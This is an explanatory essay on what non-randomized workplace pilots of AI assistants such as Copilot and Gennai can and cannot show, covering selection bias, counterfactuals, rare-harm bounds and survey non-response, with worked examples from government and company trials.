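# What non-randomized institutional pilots can and cannot reveal about the effects of AI assistants

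## Why a pilot's results do not speak for themselves

An AI assistant is software that uses a large language model to draft and summarize text and answer questions. Examples include ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and Teams. Before paying for such a tool for all its staff, an institution often runs a pilot in which some of them use it for a few months, then decides whether to extend it to the rest.

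Large purchases can follow a pilot. In June 2026 NHS England, which runs England's public health service, announced in *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* that 505,000 staff would get Copilot. The deal is worth roughly £120 million, according to The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*. It followed a pilot with more than 30,000 workers in 90 NHS organizations. The pilot's main reported result was an average saving of 43 minutes per person per day.

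Most pilots of this kind are run in similar ways. Licenses are scarce, so they go to staff who volunteer or are nominated. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave out its 3,549 licenses first come, first served, according to *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). Participants get training and support. In the Australian government's 2024 Copilot trial, which the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) helped to evaluate, Microsoft provided training sessions, guides and tutorials. Near the end, the institution surveys participants about time saved, satisfaction and quality, and often surveys no one else. A British cross-government trial with 20,000 civil servants reported 26 minutes saved per day, but DWP points out that the trial relied on participants' own reports and had no formal comparison group of people without the tool.

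Ministries run these pilots with their own officials, and hospitals include doctors, ward clerks and medical secretaries. Private firms run similar pilots before they commit to licenses for all their staff. School systems, including those in Northern Ireland and Iceland, run them with teachers. Google's *How AI is giving Northern Ireland teachers time back* says that 100 teachers in the Northern Irish pilot used Gemini for six months. They reported saving about ten hours a week, according to Digital Watch's *Northern Ireland teachers reclaim hours with AI*.

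A number like that may be a poor basis for a decision about a whole workforce, for three reasons. Participants' impressions may not match what happened. Something other than the tool may have caused what happened. And the tool may affect other workers differently than it affected the participants.

### From felt to real

In the newest large example, Japan's Digital Agency opened a trial of Gennai, the government's own AI assistant, to about 180,000 officials in May 2026, and 6,439 of them answered a web survey between August and September. The agency reported that 71.7% of users were satisfied and that the tool saved each user 1.83 hours a week. Both figures come from the 3,078 respondents who used Gennai at least once a week, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026).

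The agency calculated the hours from users' own estimates. Each user picked a band, such as "one to three hours less", and the agency replaced it with its midpoint (two hours for that one). It counted "ten hours or more" as ten, counted both "hardly any change" and "don't know" as zero, and took the average. The arithmetic is sound, and counting "don't know" as zero is cautious, but the calculation uses no record of anyone's work. The same is true of the 43 minutes in the NHS, which Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* describes as participants' self-reported savings.

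People can feel faster at work without their organization getting more done. The UK Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licenses in late 2024, about 70% of them to volunteers, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. Many participants noticed time savings in their own jobs. But Civil Service World's *Copilot* reported that the department's evaluators found no evidence that those savings had raised productivity, and that staff outside the pilot had not noticed participants getting more done. This doesn't show that there was no gain, since a three-month pilot can easily miss a modest one. But it is enough reason not to treat reported time savings as increased output.

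### From a difference to a cause

Suppose a department has completely solved the measurement problem. It has 1,000 officials who write reports, and it counts finished reports from its filing system, so the count doesn't depend on anyone's memory or mood. It offers an AI assistant to whoever wants one. Two hundred officials volunteer, and the other 800 carry on as before. In October the volunteers finish an average of 13 reports each, and the others finish 10. Did the assistant add three reports a month?

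To answer, the department would need to know how many reports the volunteers would have finished that same October without the assistant. This missing number is called the counterfactual. We can think of each official as having two potential outcomes, the output with the tool and the output without it. The tool's effect on that official is the difference between them. Only one of the two ever happens, so nobody can observe the effect on a single person. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, sets out this framework and traces it to papers by Donald Rubin in the 1970s and Paul Holland in 1986.

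In an invented department the author can look behind the curtain. Here are both potential outcomes for both groups, in reports per person per month:

| Group | Staff | Without the tool | With the tool | Effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 200 | 12 (hidden) | 13 | 1 |
| Others | 800 | 10 | 10.5 (hidden) | 0.5 |

The department sees only that the volunteers finished 13 reports with the assistant and their colleagues finished 10 without it. But the volunteers were already more productive, and would have finished 12 without the assistant. So 2 of the 3 extra reports come from the existing difference between the groups, and 1 comes from the assistant.

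observed difference = effect on participants + selection bias

13 − 10 = (13 − 12) + (12 − 10)

3 = 1 + 2

The effect on participants, which the literature calls the average treatment effect on the treated, is the tool's average effect on those who took part, here one report a month. Selection bias is the difference between users and non-users that would exist even without the tool, here two reports a month. The equation holds for any pilot because it only subtracts the hidden 12 and adds it back. But the department knows only the left-hand side, a gap of 3. That gap could reflect an effect of 3 with no selection bias, an effect of 0 with a bias of 3, or a harmful tool with an effect of −1 and a bias of 4. More staff and a bigger survey would measure the gap more precisely but would not show how much of it is due to the tool.

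Angrist and Pischke show how badly a raw comparison can mislead. In a large 2005 American health survey, people rated their own health from 1 for excellent to 5 for poor. Those who had spent a night in a hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, and those who had not averaged 2.07. The obvious explanation is that sick people go to hospitals and remain less healthy than the average person even after treatment that helped them. Someone who overlooked this would conclude from the averages that hospitals make people sicker.

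One would usually expect selection to make an AI assistant look more useful than it is, because keen and capable people tend to volunteer. In the Australian trial, 73% of those who answered the pre-use survey were already optimistic about Copilot, and DTA warns of a likely positive bias. But selection can also hide a benefit. If the department's volunteers had been the officials who were falling behind, and would have finished only 9 reports without help, the assistant would have raised their output to 10, the same as everyone else's, and it would have looked worthless.

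Selection bias arises from confounders, which are things that influence both who gets the tool and the outcome. Experience could be one in the department, because officials who know the work well quickly see what to hand over to software, so they volunteer, and they write faster even without it. A manager who nominates the best performers creates another. A noisy corridor that slows down half the staff is not a confounder if it doesn't affect who volunteers. Where personnel records show experience, an analyst can compare volunteers with equally experienced colleagues, but can't do the same for curiosity or ambition, which the records don't show.

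### What random allocation does

Suppose the department instead runs a lottery among its 200 volunteers, giving 100 of them the assistant in October and the other 100 the assistant in the new year. Apart from chance differences, the two groups are equally keen and experienced, because nothing about a person affects which group they are in. Without the tool both groups would average 12 reports, so the selection term is 12 − 12 = 0. The group with the assistant averages 13 and the waiting group averages 12, so the effect on participants is 1 report.

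In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the tool. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, recommends this because it produces groups that on average differ only in whether they had the tool. The government's evaluation handbook, the *Magenta Book* (2026), adds that randomization deals with unknown factors as well as known ones. That is a large advantage over any statistical adjustment, because randomization balances a factor such as ambition, on average, even if nobody has thought of it or measured it.

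A lottery balances the groups only on average, though. Suppose the department draws just ten names from all 1,000 staff. It should expect two volunteers among them, but it might draw five. Those ten would have averaged 11 reports each without the tool, against about 10.4 for everyone else, so they would start with a lead of 0.6 reports that the tool did not produce. Larger lotteries make such imbalances smaller and rarer, and statisticians can calculate how large they are likely to be, which they cannot do for the bias that comes from volunteering.

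Clever analysis cannot replace knowing how people came to have the tool. In his textbook chapter *Unconfoundedness*, Scott Cunningham points out that subtracting one average from another is the same calculation in a lottery and in a volunteer pilot, and that whether the difference can be read as an effect depends on how the tool was given out.

Even when licenses are assigned by a fair lottery, the tool can affect people who don't have it, which evaluators call a spillover. The comparison relies on those people's output being what it would have been if nobody had the tool. In the Japanese survey, some officials worried that work was moving from colleagues who cannot or will not use AI to those who can. If that happens in the department, the volunteers' count goes up and the others' count goes down, and part of the gap is only reports moving from one group to the other.

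### Why "before and after" is not a way out

An institution with no comparison group can still compare participants with their own earlier results. This removes the differences between people, but it assumes that their results would have stayed the same without the assistant. Suppose the department's volunteers finished 11 reports each in August, when many were on vacation, and 13 each in October with the assistant. The improvement looks like 2 reports each, but if they would have finished 12 in October without the assistant, it added only 1.

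Other things besides the season change during a pilot. Workload varies for reasons unrelated to the tool, and people write more reports when more are due. People put in extra effort when a tool is new, and that effort may fade. They may also behave differently because they know that someone is studying them. Other tools become available, and the tool on trial changes too. According to DTA, Microsoft released 60 updates to Copilot during the Australian trial.

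Productivity in the NHS's acute trusts, which run general hospitals, rose by 2.7% between April 2024 and March 2025. The UK government's announcement of the pilot results, *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*, attributes the rise partly to technology and AI and partly to changes in elective, outpatient and emergency care. A typical hospital that introduced an assistant during that year and compared its productivity with the year before would have found an improvement even if nobody had used the assistant.

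Japan's Digital Agency plans a second survey for around January 2027 to see what has changed since it added AI agents to Gennai in October. By then it will also have been training officials who rarely use the system. Parliament's ordinary session also opens in January, which gives ministries answers to draft. Any of these could explain a rise or fall in the reported savings.

The Japanese survey also shows that working without the tool does not always mean working without AI. Of the 3,361 respondents who hardly ever used Gennai or never had, 994 said that they regularly used some other AI service. Comparing Gennai's users with this group would show what Gennai does compared with a mixture of no AI and rival AI, rather than what AI does for an official. That comparison would still be useful to someone deciding whether to keep paying for Gennai. The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI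 Interventions* asks evaluators to document what business as usual consists of before the tool arrives, which matters more now that free chatbots are available in any browser.

### From participants to everyone

Return to the department, and suppose that its lottery among volunteers has gone well. It now knows that the assistant adds one report a month for people who wanted it. The director would like to buy it for all 1,000 staff. The number that matters for this is the effect on everyone, the average effect if the whole institution had the tool, which the literature calls the average treatment effect. It is the average of the two groups' effects, weighted by their size:

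(200 × 1 + 800 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000 = 0.6

The assistant helps the other 800 less, perhaps because it is less suited to their reports or because they have less patience with it. A lottery among volunteers cannot show this because none of the 800 took part, but one across the whole department could. Each half would contain about 100 volunteers and 400 others, and the half with the assistant would average 11 reports, compared with 10.4 for the half without it.

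So the original gap of 3 consists of an average effect of 0.6 across all staff, a selection bias of 2, and a further 0.4 because the tool helps participants more than it would help the average member of staff. Cunningham calls this last part heterogeneous treatment effect bias. A director who multiplied the raw gap by 1,000 would plan for 3,000 extra reports a month, and one who multiplied the effect on participants would plan for 1,000, but the department would get only 600.

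The relevant effect depends on what the department is about to buy. To decide whether to renew its 200 existing licenses, it needs the effect on participants, which 0.6 would understate. But 0.6 would overstate the benefit of buying 800 more, because each new license would add half a report a month, half as much as each existing one.

Institutions often skip this step. When NHS England announced Copilot for half a million people, it said the tools could free up an average of two days a month. That is 43 minutes per working day, the same as the pilot participants' average, so NHS England applied the pilot's result unchanged to a workforce more than fifteen times the size of the pilot group. The Japanese average of 1.83 hours a week would fall to about 0.87 across everyone who answered the survey if the 3,361 respondents who seldom or never used Gennai saved nothing with it. Even that figure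 leaves out the more than 170,000 officials who did not answer.

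## Sorting the questions a pilot is asked to answer

Much of what an institution wants to learn from a pilot is not about effects. A hospital can find out whether Copilot runs on its ward computers by installing it on one. Only some questions depend on the missing counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the assistant, and it helps to identify them before writing a survey.

Official aims tend to mix these questions together. In *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), a briefing from the month the Gennai trial began, Japan's Digital Agency (デジタル庁) said it wanted every official to master AI and to raise the productivity and quality of their work. The trial can show whether officials mastered the tool, but not whether it made them more productive.

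A descriptive question about a pilot is one that a complete recording of it, with every screen, prompt and document, would settle. Examples include how many officials opened the tool on a given day and whether a meeting summary credited a decision to the wrong person. A causal question, such as whether officials finished more work because of the tool, also depends on how much they would have finished without it, which nobody can record.

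### Use, failures, support and cost

Technical faults show up as soon as people try to use an assistant for work. *Evaluation findings*, a summary of the Australian Copilot trial, lists trouble reaching Copilot in Outlook, poor functionality in Excel, and problems combining it with the accessibility software JAWS and with Janusseal, a program for labeling sensitive information. An agency that relies on JAWS needs to know about such problems before it buys Copilot, and it can find them by testing the two together on one laptop.

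The software's own logs are the best source for measuring how much people use an assistant. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) took its usage figures from Microsoft's dashboard, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. In an average week, 64% of license holders used Copilot at least once, and on an average working day about 30% did. Daily use peaked on October 8, when half of license holders used it. Over the pilot's 63 working days, users averaged 72 actions each, or 1.14 a day, not adjusted for vacations, sickness or part-time work.

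On each working day, 30 of every 100 license holders used Copilot, which makes 150 person-days over a five-day week. About 64 used it at least once during the week, so the average weekly user used it on 2.3 days. Usage data can also help check claims about benefits. For these license holders to save 26 minutes a day, as participants in the British cross-government trial said they did, each action would have to save about 23 minutes. Summarizing a long meeting might save that much time, but making an email more polite would not.

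The dashboard gave no figures for individuals, so the department could not tell how much a few enthusiasts raised the average, or whether the 30% on Monday were the same people as the 30% on Tuesday. Its figure may therefore describe a different pattern from the one in *Evaluation findings*, which reports that one in three Australian participants used Copilot daily. An institution can avoid this ambiguity by agreeing with the supplier, before the pilot starts, on anonymous counts for each user.

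Even a purely descriptive figure needs the right denominator. Around 10% to 15% of DBT's license holders used Copilot in Word, Teams or Outlook each day, while use in Excel never passed 7%. Copilot may be less helpful with spreadsheets, or fewer officials may open a spreadsheet on a typical day. The department had no data on general use of the programs, so it could not distinguish between these explanations.

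Logs by application don't show what people were trying to do, so the department asked participants to keep a diary for a week, and 300 of them recorded 1,424 uses. The most common use was transcribing or summarizing a meeting (234), followed by writing an email (167). Only 17 involved reviewing code, and 14 involved scheduling.

A study of only a tool's users misses people who have access to it but don't use it. The Gennai survey included both groups. 日本時事新聞 reports that 31.2% of the 6,439 respondents had registered but rarely or never used the assistant. Another 1,349 had not registered, which brings the share of respondents who made little or no use of it to 52%. Only 669, about one in ten, used Gennai almost every day.

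The Digital Agency asked the 3,361 people who seldom or never used Gennai why, and allowed more than one answer. The most common reason, given by 1,166 people, was not knowing how to use it. Another 925 saw no need for it in their work, 547 said the nature of their job gave them no use for AI, and 271 said they had no account. Only 53 said their managers or organization did not encourage its use. Training might help people who don't know how to use the tool, but officials whose jobs have no use for it may not need a license. Among weekly users, 627 had spent effort correcting or reworking the output, 428 had experienced slow responses or errors, and 304 had been unsure what information they were allowed to enter.

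Evaluators easily confuse the descriptive question of what support people want with the causal question of whether that support works. DBT found that participants who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves Copilot were more satisfied with it, while attendance at departmental sessions mostly had no clear relationship with satisfaction. The department concluded that self-led training was more effective. In the Australian trial, 75% of those with three or more forms of training felt confident using Copilot, 28 percentage points more than those with one form, and *Evaluation findings* attributes this to the training. But people who already like a tool are more willing to spend hours learning it. DBT could have learned more by offering the same training to half of the participants, chosen by lottery, a month before the rest.

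Changes in use raise the same difficulty. デジタル庁 (2025) published weekly counts of Gennai users among its own staff and noted that transfers, busy periods in parliament, changes to the interface and growing skill might all have affected the counts.

Calculating cost mostly means adding up invoices and the hours staff spend on training and support. It helps to divide the total by the number of people who use the tool as well as by the number of licenses. If a license costs £100 and 64% of holders are active in a given week, the institution pays about £156 per weekly user. These figures don't show whether the tool pays for itself, which is a causal question.

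### What one case can prove

A single case is enough to show that something can happen. One DBT participant with a hearing disability explained that meetings had required complete concentration, and that Copilot made it possible to recall quickly what people had said and join in. This shows that the tool can help in this way, even if few others use it that way. Similarly, one invented figure in a ministerial briefing shows that the tool can invent figures. To convince others of such an error, the institution should keep the prompt, the output, the date and the source that shows the figure is wrong.

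Success stories often contain a causal claim too. One Japanese official reported finishing guidelines in about three months without a contractor. The office had previously paid for outside work that took six months to a year. If the account is accurate, officials can produce such guidelines in-house with Gennai's help. This does not show that Gennai halved the time, since the same officials might have finished faster than the contractor without Gennai.

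One case also doesn't show how often something happens, and surveys help less with this than they appear to. In the DBT diaries, 22% of respondents said that Copilot had at some point given them false or misleading information presented as fact. Another 43% said it had not, 11% were unsure, and most of the rest did not answer. So about a third of those who gave a definite answer had noticed an error. The share of outputs that were faulty could be far lower than this or, if users missed many errors, higher. The share of people who notice an error also depends on how they use the tool. In interviews, participants who used Copilot only lightly, for instance to polish an email they had already written, tended to report few errors.

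The Gennai figures have similar limits. Of the 3,078 weekly users, 949 said they had received answers with low accuracy or reliability. The agency asked only weekly users this question, so the 949 do not include anyone who stopped using Gennai after a few bad answers.

An institution could estimate an AI tool's error rate by drawing 200 outputs at random from its logs and having someone who knows the subject check each against its source. If 14 contained a material error, the estimated rate would be 7%. This requires no comparison group. But a director who wants to know whether 7% is worse than before would also need a sample of work that staff did without the tool, and a checker who doesn't know which work was done with it.

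### When nobody reports a harm

Suppose 560 people take part in a three-month pilot and none reports that the tool exposed confidential information. How much should that reassure the institution?

Let *p* be the chance that a participant suffers the harm during the pilot. One participant escapes it with probability 1 − *p*, and if the cases are independent, all 560 escape it with probability (1 − *p*)⁵⁶⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

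(1 − *p*)⁵⁶⁰ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is very close to e^(−560*p*), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 560*p* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 0.54%. If the true rate were any higher, a pilot of this size would have had less than a 5% chance of recording no cases. In general, after zero cases among *n* people, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

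| True rate of the harm | Chance that 560 participants report none | Expected cases among 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.4% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 187 (the upper limit) | 5% | about 540 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 57% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 10 |

The pilot has therefore practically ruled out a harm that affects one user in a hundred. But it would more likely than not miss a harm that would affect 100 people after a rollout to 100,000. To lower the upper limit to 1 in 10,000, an institution would need to find no cases among about 30,000 participants, roughly the number in the NHS pilot.

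This assumes that everyone who suffers the harm notices and reports it. If only 32% of participants respond, as with the DBT diaries, the zero covers 179 people instead of 560, and the upper limit rises to 1.7%, or about 1,700 people in 100,000. *令和７年度第３回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026), the Digital Agency's summary of reports from 25 Japanese ministries and agencies, provides a real example of a zero. All 25 had started using generative AI, 18 of them throughout the organization, and none had recorded a risk case by the end of December 2025. How reassuring this is depends on what they counted as a risk case and on how many officials who noticed one would have told their superiors.

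The rule also assumes that participants resemble the people who will use the tool later. Participants may be more careful, especially during an evaluation. Some DBT participants who were unsure of the rules held back more than they needed to, and one worried that the information "might be sensitive". Colleagues who are given the tool routinely might not hesitate. But enthusiasts use a tool more, which gives them more chances to encounter problems.

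Cases may not be independent either. If the 560 participants work in 20 offices, and a leak depends on how each office has set its file permissions, then the pilot has tested closer to 20 settings than 560 people. Zero failures in 20 leaves an upper limit of about 14% on the risk. The 0.54% limit also covers only three months. If the risk stays the same each quarter, the limit for a full year is roughly 2%.

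For some harms, even a full count would not show how many the tool caused. If the tool's output cites a court case that doesn't exist, the error clearly came from the tool. But officials were sending confidential files to the wrong address long before they had AI assistants, so five such mistakes during a pilot reveal little about the tool's effect until the institution knows how many to expect without it.

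### Harms that are slow or fall on others

A bigger pilot makes rare harms easier to detect, but not harms that take years to appear. Australian participants worried that staff would lose the ability to summarize and write, and one feared that they and their colleagues would "lack deep knowledge of topics". Someone who has drafted briefings for ten years is unlikely to lose the skill in three months, but a recruit who has never drafted one without help may not acquire it. That gap would show only when the recruit has to judge someone else's draft. The DBT evaluation could not assess long-term effects, and it had no pre-pilot data on participants to compare with later results.

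Dependence can appear sooner. When the DBT pilot ended, some participants found it hard to go back to working without Copilot, and disabled users seemed to find it harder. That may be a warning sign, or it may just mean that they had lost something useful. One participant had seen AI become "more of a crutch than a tool" in an earlier private-sector job. Institutions can become dependent too. Australian participants raised the risk of lock-in, where an agency builds so much of its work around one supplier that it cannot easily leave. A pilot is a poor test of lock-in because everyone knows it will end and keeps the old way of working available.

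Participants' satisfaction gives no information about how a pilot affects people who never took part. A citizen who receives a letter with the wrong deadline will not fill in the staff survey, and probably won't know that software drafted the letter. In one of the Australian surveys, 61% of managers could not confidently identify Copilot's output, so members of the public have little chance of doing so. *Evaluation findings* also raises the possibility that Copilot misspells First Nations words or misuses First Nations images. Staff who don't know the language would miss a mistake that the community concerned would see at once. To learn about these effects, an institution has to look at complaints and corrections, or check a sample of what it sends out.

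The table sets out the least evidence that would give a usable answer to each of the common questions.

| Question | Comparison needed? | Least evidence for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool run on our systems? | No | A trial installation with each important program, including accessibility software |
| How many people use it, and how often? | No | Usage logs covering everyone who has access |
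| What do people use it for? | No | A one-week diary from a random sample of users |
| Can it fail in a particular way? | No | One documented case that a colleague can check |
| How often is its output wrong? | No | A random sample of outputs, checked against their sources |
| Does it make more mistakes than staff do? | Yes | Similar work with and without the tool, graded blind |
| What support do people want? | No | A survey of users and non-users |
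| Does training help? | Yes | The same training for some participants now and others later |
| What does it cost? | No | Invoices, plus staff hours for training and support |
| Does it save time or increase output? | Yes | Work records for users and for similar people without the tool |
| Does it cause a rare harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 users? | Only if the harm also occurs without the tool | About 30,000 participants, full reporting and no cases |
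| Does it weaken skills? | Yes | Tests without the tool at the start and a year or more later, for users and a comparison group |
| Does it harm the public? | Usually | Complaints, corrections or outcomes for people whom staff serve with and without the tool |

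## Tracing who joined, who used the tool and who answered

In the pilot at the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), 72% of respondents said they were satisfied with Copilot. To be counted, a person had to be eligible for a license, volunteer or be picked for one, receive it, and return a survey. Most also had to use the tool enough to form an opinion. People drop out at each step, and if they differ from those who stay, the final figure describes only those who stayed. It helps to work backward from the reported figure, noting how many people were left at each step.

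DBT gave about 70% of its 1,000 licenses to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of UK-based staff, stratified by directorate and grade so that it would resemble the department. It asked license holders to keep the week-long diary whether or not they had used Copilot. It received 312 diaries and permission to use the data from 300. Of those 300, 82% came from volunteers and 18% from the random sample.

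| | All | Volunteers | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a license | 1,000 | about 700 | about 300 |
| Returned a usable diary | 300 | 246 | 54 |
| Response rate | 30% | about 35% | about 18% |

DBT itself reports a response rate of 32%, which implies that it counted about 940 license holders. It did not ask the analysts working on the evaluation to complete diaries, which may explain part of the difference.

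Either way, volunteers were about twice as likely to respond as people who got Copilot without asking for it. This may be because they were more enthusiastic, or because they had to agree to take part in the evaluation before they could have a license. The gap also affected DBT's other research, because DBT chose its interviewees from people who had returned a diary and found its comparison group by asking those people to name a colleague in a similar job.

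### Who joins

Volunteers can differ from their colleagues in two ways, with different consequences. Selection on level means they would perform better or worse than others even without the tool. Selection on gain means the tool helps them more than it would help others, typically because people join when they expect to benefit. The invented department had both, since its volunteers were already more productive than their colleagues and gained more from the assistant.

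People who join a program can start out better than non-participants on one outcome and worse on another. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, by Jones, Molitor and Reif, studied a wellness program for university employees in Illinois. In the year before the program began, employees who later took part had spent an average of $1,384 less on medical care than those who did not, but they were more likely to have taken sick leave. Even before the program began, a simple comparison of the two groups would have made it look good for medical costs and bad for attendance.

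Selection on gain is harder to notice because the estimated effect can still be correct for participants, as in the department's lottery among volunteers, and mislead only when someone applies it to everyone else. Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, therefore check separately whether a study's estimate is correct for its participants and whether it is correct for the population they came from.

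An experiment with electricity prices shows how big this mistake can be. A utility in Sacramento, California, invited randomly chosen households to join a plan with higher prices at peak times, and 20% did. It put other randomly chosen households on the plan unless they objected, and over 90% stayed. *Default Effects and Follow-on Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) found that households that stayed but would not have signed up reduced their peak use by about half as much as those that signed up.

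Suppose a household that signs up saves 2 units of electricity. Automatically enrolling 100 households would save about 110 units, with 40 coming from the 20 willing households and 70 from about 70 passive ones. Someone who had studied only households that sign up would expect 200. But 110 units is still much more than the 40 the utility would get by inviting people to join, so a wider rollout can still be worthwhile when its average effect is disappointing.

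People may volunteer without working out how much they will gain. In Sacramento, households that stood to save more money from the plan were no more likely to join it, and Fowlie and colleagues think inattention explains the choices better than expected savings do. Perhaps people who read the letter and signed up were also more likely to remember to turn down the air conditioning. Similarly, staff who try a new assistant on the first day may be the ones who will put the most effort into learning it.

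When managers nominate the participants, a pilot can also make a tool look less effective than it is. In early 2024 the Chinese online retailer Alibaba ran a randomized trial of an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested solutions to the service agents chatting with them. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average customer rating across all agents rose. Ratings improved for agents whose earlier ratings had been low but fell for the top fifth. If Alibaba had tried the assistant only on its best agents, it would have concluded that the tool made service worse.

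Eligibility rules can have the same effect as volunteering. All 5,940 agents in the Alibaba trial had been in the job for less than a year. If experienced agents respond to the assistant as the top-rated beginners did, the trial's average gain is higher than the gain a workforce with many experienced agents would see.

### Who uses it

Of the 2,895 Alibaba agents who received access, 17.9% never used the assistant and 6.2% used it in every chat. Newer agents and those with lower ratings tended to use it more. A simple comparison of heavy users with non-users would therefore have compared weaker agents with stronger ones, and could have made a helpful tool look harmful.

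Leaving out non-users causes a different problem for an institution that pays for every license. Ni and colleagues found that access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, averaged over everyone who had it. They estimate that using it in every chat, instead of in none, raised ratings by 0.184 points. The larger estimate is relevant to an agent deciding whether to use the assistant, but a company that buys it for everyone gets a gain closer to 0.042 points unless it can persuade more people to use it.

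People who don't use a tool may also be less likely to answer questions about it. DBT asked for diaries from non-users too, but only 3% of its respondents said they had not used Copilot during the pilot. In an average week, 36% of license holders did not use it. These figures are not directly comparable, since someone can skip a week and still be a user, but they suggest that few of the people who gave up early or never started submitted diaries.

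### Did the diaries need weighting?

Evaluators often correct for uneven response by weighting, or counting some people's answers more heavily so that each group has its proper share. The Department for Business and Trade considered weighting but decided against it. Volunteers were overrepresented among respondents, and chance alone would produce so large an imbalance only about one time in a million. But satisfaction did not differ significantly between volunteers and the random sample, and most other characteristics, such as age and grade, matched. The department concluded that it could consider the respondents representative, though it warned that unknown biases might remain.

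With only 54 respondents from the random sample, the satisfaction test could easily miss a real difference. As a rough guide, if about 72% of each group were satisfied, the gap between the two groups' percentages would have a standard error of

√(0.72 × 0.28 × (1/246 + 1/54)) ≈ 0.068

or 6.8 percentage points. DBT called a result significant if it passed at the 90% confidence level, which here requires a gap of about 11 points. If the random sample were really 10 points less satisfied, a test like this would fail to detect it more often than not. The real test was probably weaker, since 19% of respondents left the satisfaction question blank.

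Weighting would hardly have changed the headline figure, though. Suppose that 74% of volunteers and 64% of the random sample were satisfied, which is consistent with 72% overall. Weighting the random sample back up to 30% of the total would lower the result to 71%. The figure for ordinary staff, most of whom presumably did not volunteer, would be nearer 64%. DBT reported that the two groups' satisfaction rates did not differ significantly, but publishing both rates would have been more informative.

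Neither the test nor the weights could correct for the license holders who did not respond. The 54 who did were a self-selected 18% of the random sample, and may have been the ones who liked Copilot. Matching them to the department on age and grade offers limited reassurance, as a Norwegian study shows. In 2020 Norway's statistics agency asked a random sample of adults about their work during the first pandemic lockdown, and 47% of those invited to the online survey completed it. Because the agency had official records on everyone it invited, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (*Selection in Surveys*, 2021) could check what kind of people had not responded.

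Among people who were offered no reward, those who answered had earned 18% more before the lockdown than the population average. Weighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling left substantial bias, and increased it for some outcomes. The agency had also offered some people a chance to win a prepaid card. Those who answered only because of the better odds did not differ significantly in background from those who would have answered for nothing, but an estimated 32% of them had been furloughed or become unemployed, compared with 3% of the others. A pilot's respondents could likewise match the workforce on everything in its personnel records and still have quite different experiences of the tool from those who didn't answer.

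### How much the missing answers could matter

A reader can work out how far non-response could have distorted a percentage without knowing why people did not respond. Take DBT's figures of a 32% response rate and 72% satisfaction. The satisfied respondents make up 0.32 × 0.72 = 23% of all license holders. If none of the other 68% were satisfied, the true figure is 23%, and if all of them were, it is 91%:

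lowest = 0.32 × 0.72 = 0.23

highest = 0.32 × 0.72 + 0.68 = 0.91

These are called worst-case bounds, and the gap between them always equals the share of people who did not respond. Like DBT, this calculation counts blank answers as not satisfied. If the 19% who returned a diary but skipped the question are counted as unknown instead, the upper bound rises to about 97%.

A rate of 23% is less likely than one of 60%. The statistician William Cochran used such ranges for surveys with missing data in 1953 but gave them up because they were often so wide, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). They still show how much a claim depends on assumptions. Most license holders were satisfied only if at least about 40% of those who did not respond were, because 0.23 + 0.68 × 0.40 ≈ 0.50. That seems plausible for a popular tool, but the diaries don't show it.

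The method needs a lowest and a highest possible answer. Satisfaction ratings have both, but minutes saved do not, so the evaluator has to choose limits for them. The lower limit may need to be negative, because DBT's respondents reported that some tasks, such as scheduling, took longer with Copilot.

More responses narrow the range. If 80% of license holders had responded and 72% of them had been satisfied, the bounds would be 58% and 78%. Knowing why people did not respond can also narrow it, as *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) shows with a study of HIV in Malawi, where some results were missing only because of careless data collection. If an email fault had stopped the diary from reaching a random 200 of DBT's 1,000 license holders, the evaluators could leave those 200 out of the calculation. The response rate among the rest would be 40%, and the bounds would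 be 29% and 89%.

Individual usage logs could also narrow the bounds. If they showed that 150 of the nonrespondents had never opened Copilot, it would be reasonable not to count them as satisfied users, and the upper bound would fall from 91% to 76%.

A small follow-up survey would usually help much more. Suppose DBT had picked 60 of the 680 people who had not responded at random, telephoned them until all had answered, and found that 30 were satisfied. Its estimate for all license holders would be 0.23 + 0.68 × 0.50 = 57%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 66%. But nearly all 60 need to answer, because if only the 20 friendliest do, the follow-up has the same problem as the original survey.

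Assuming that nonrespondents were less satisfied than respondents would lower the upper bound to 72%. But when Dutz and colleagues made this kind of assumption for six employment and earnings measures, choosing the direction based on the responses, none of the resulting ranges contained the true value. Their worst-case bounds did contain the true values but were wide. For employment before the lockdown, the bounds were 30% and 83%, and the true rate was 57%.

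The likely explanation is that people fail to respond for different reasons. Some Norwegians probably saw the invitation and declined, while others never saw it. The two groups seem to have differed from the respondents in opposite directions. A pilot could have the same mixture if some people were too busy to fill in a diary and others lost interest in the tool in its first week.

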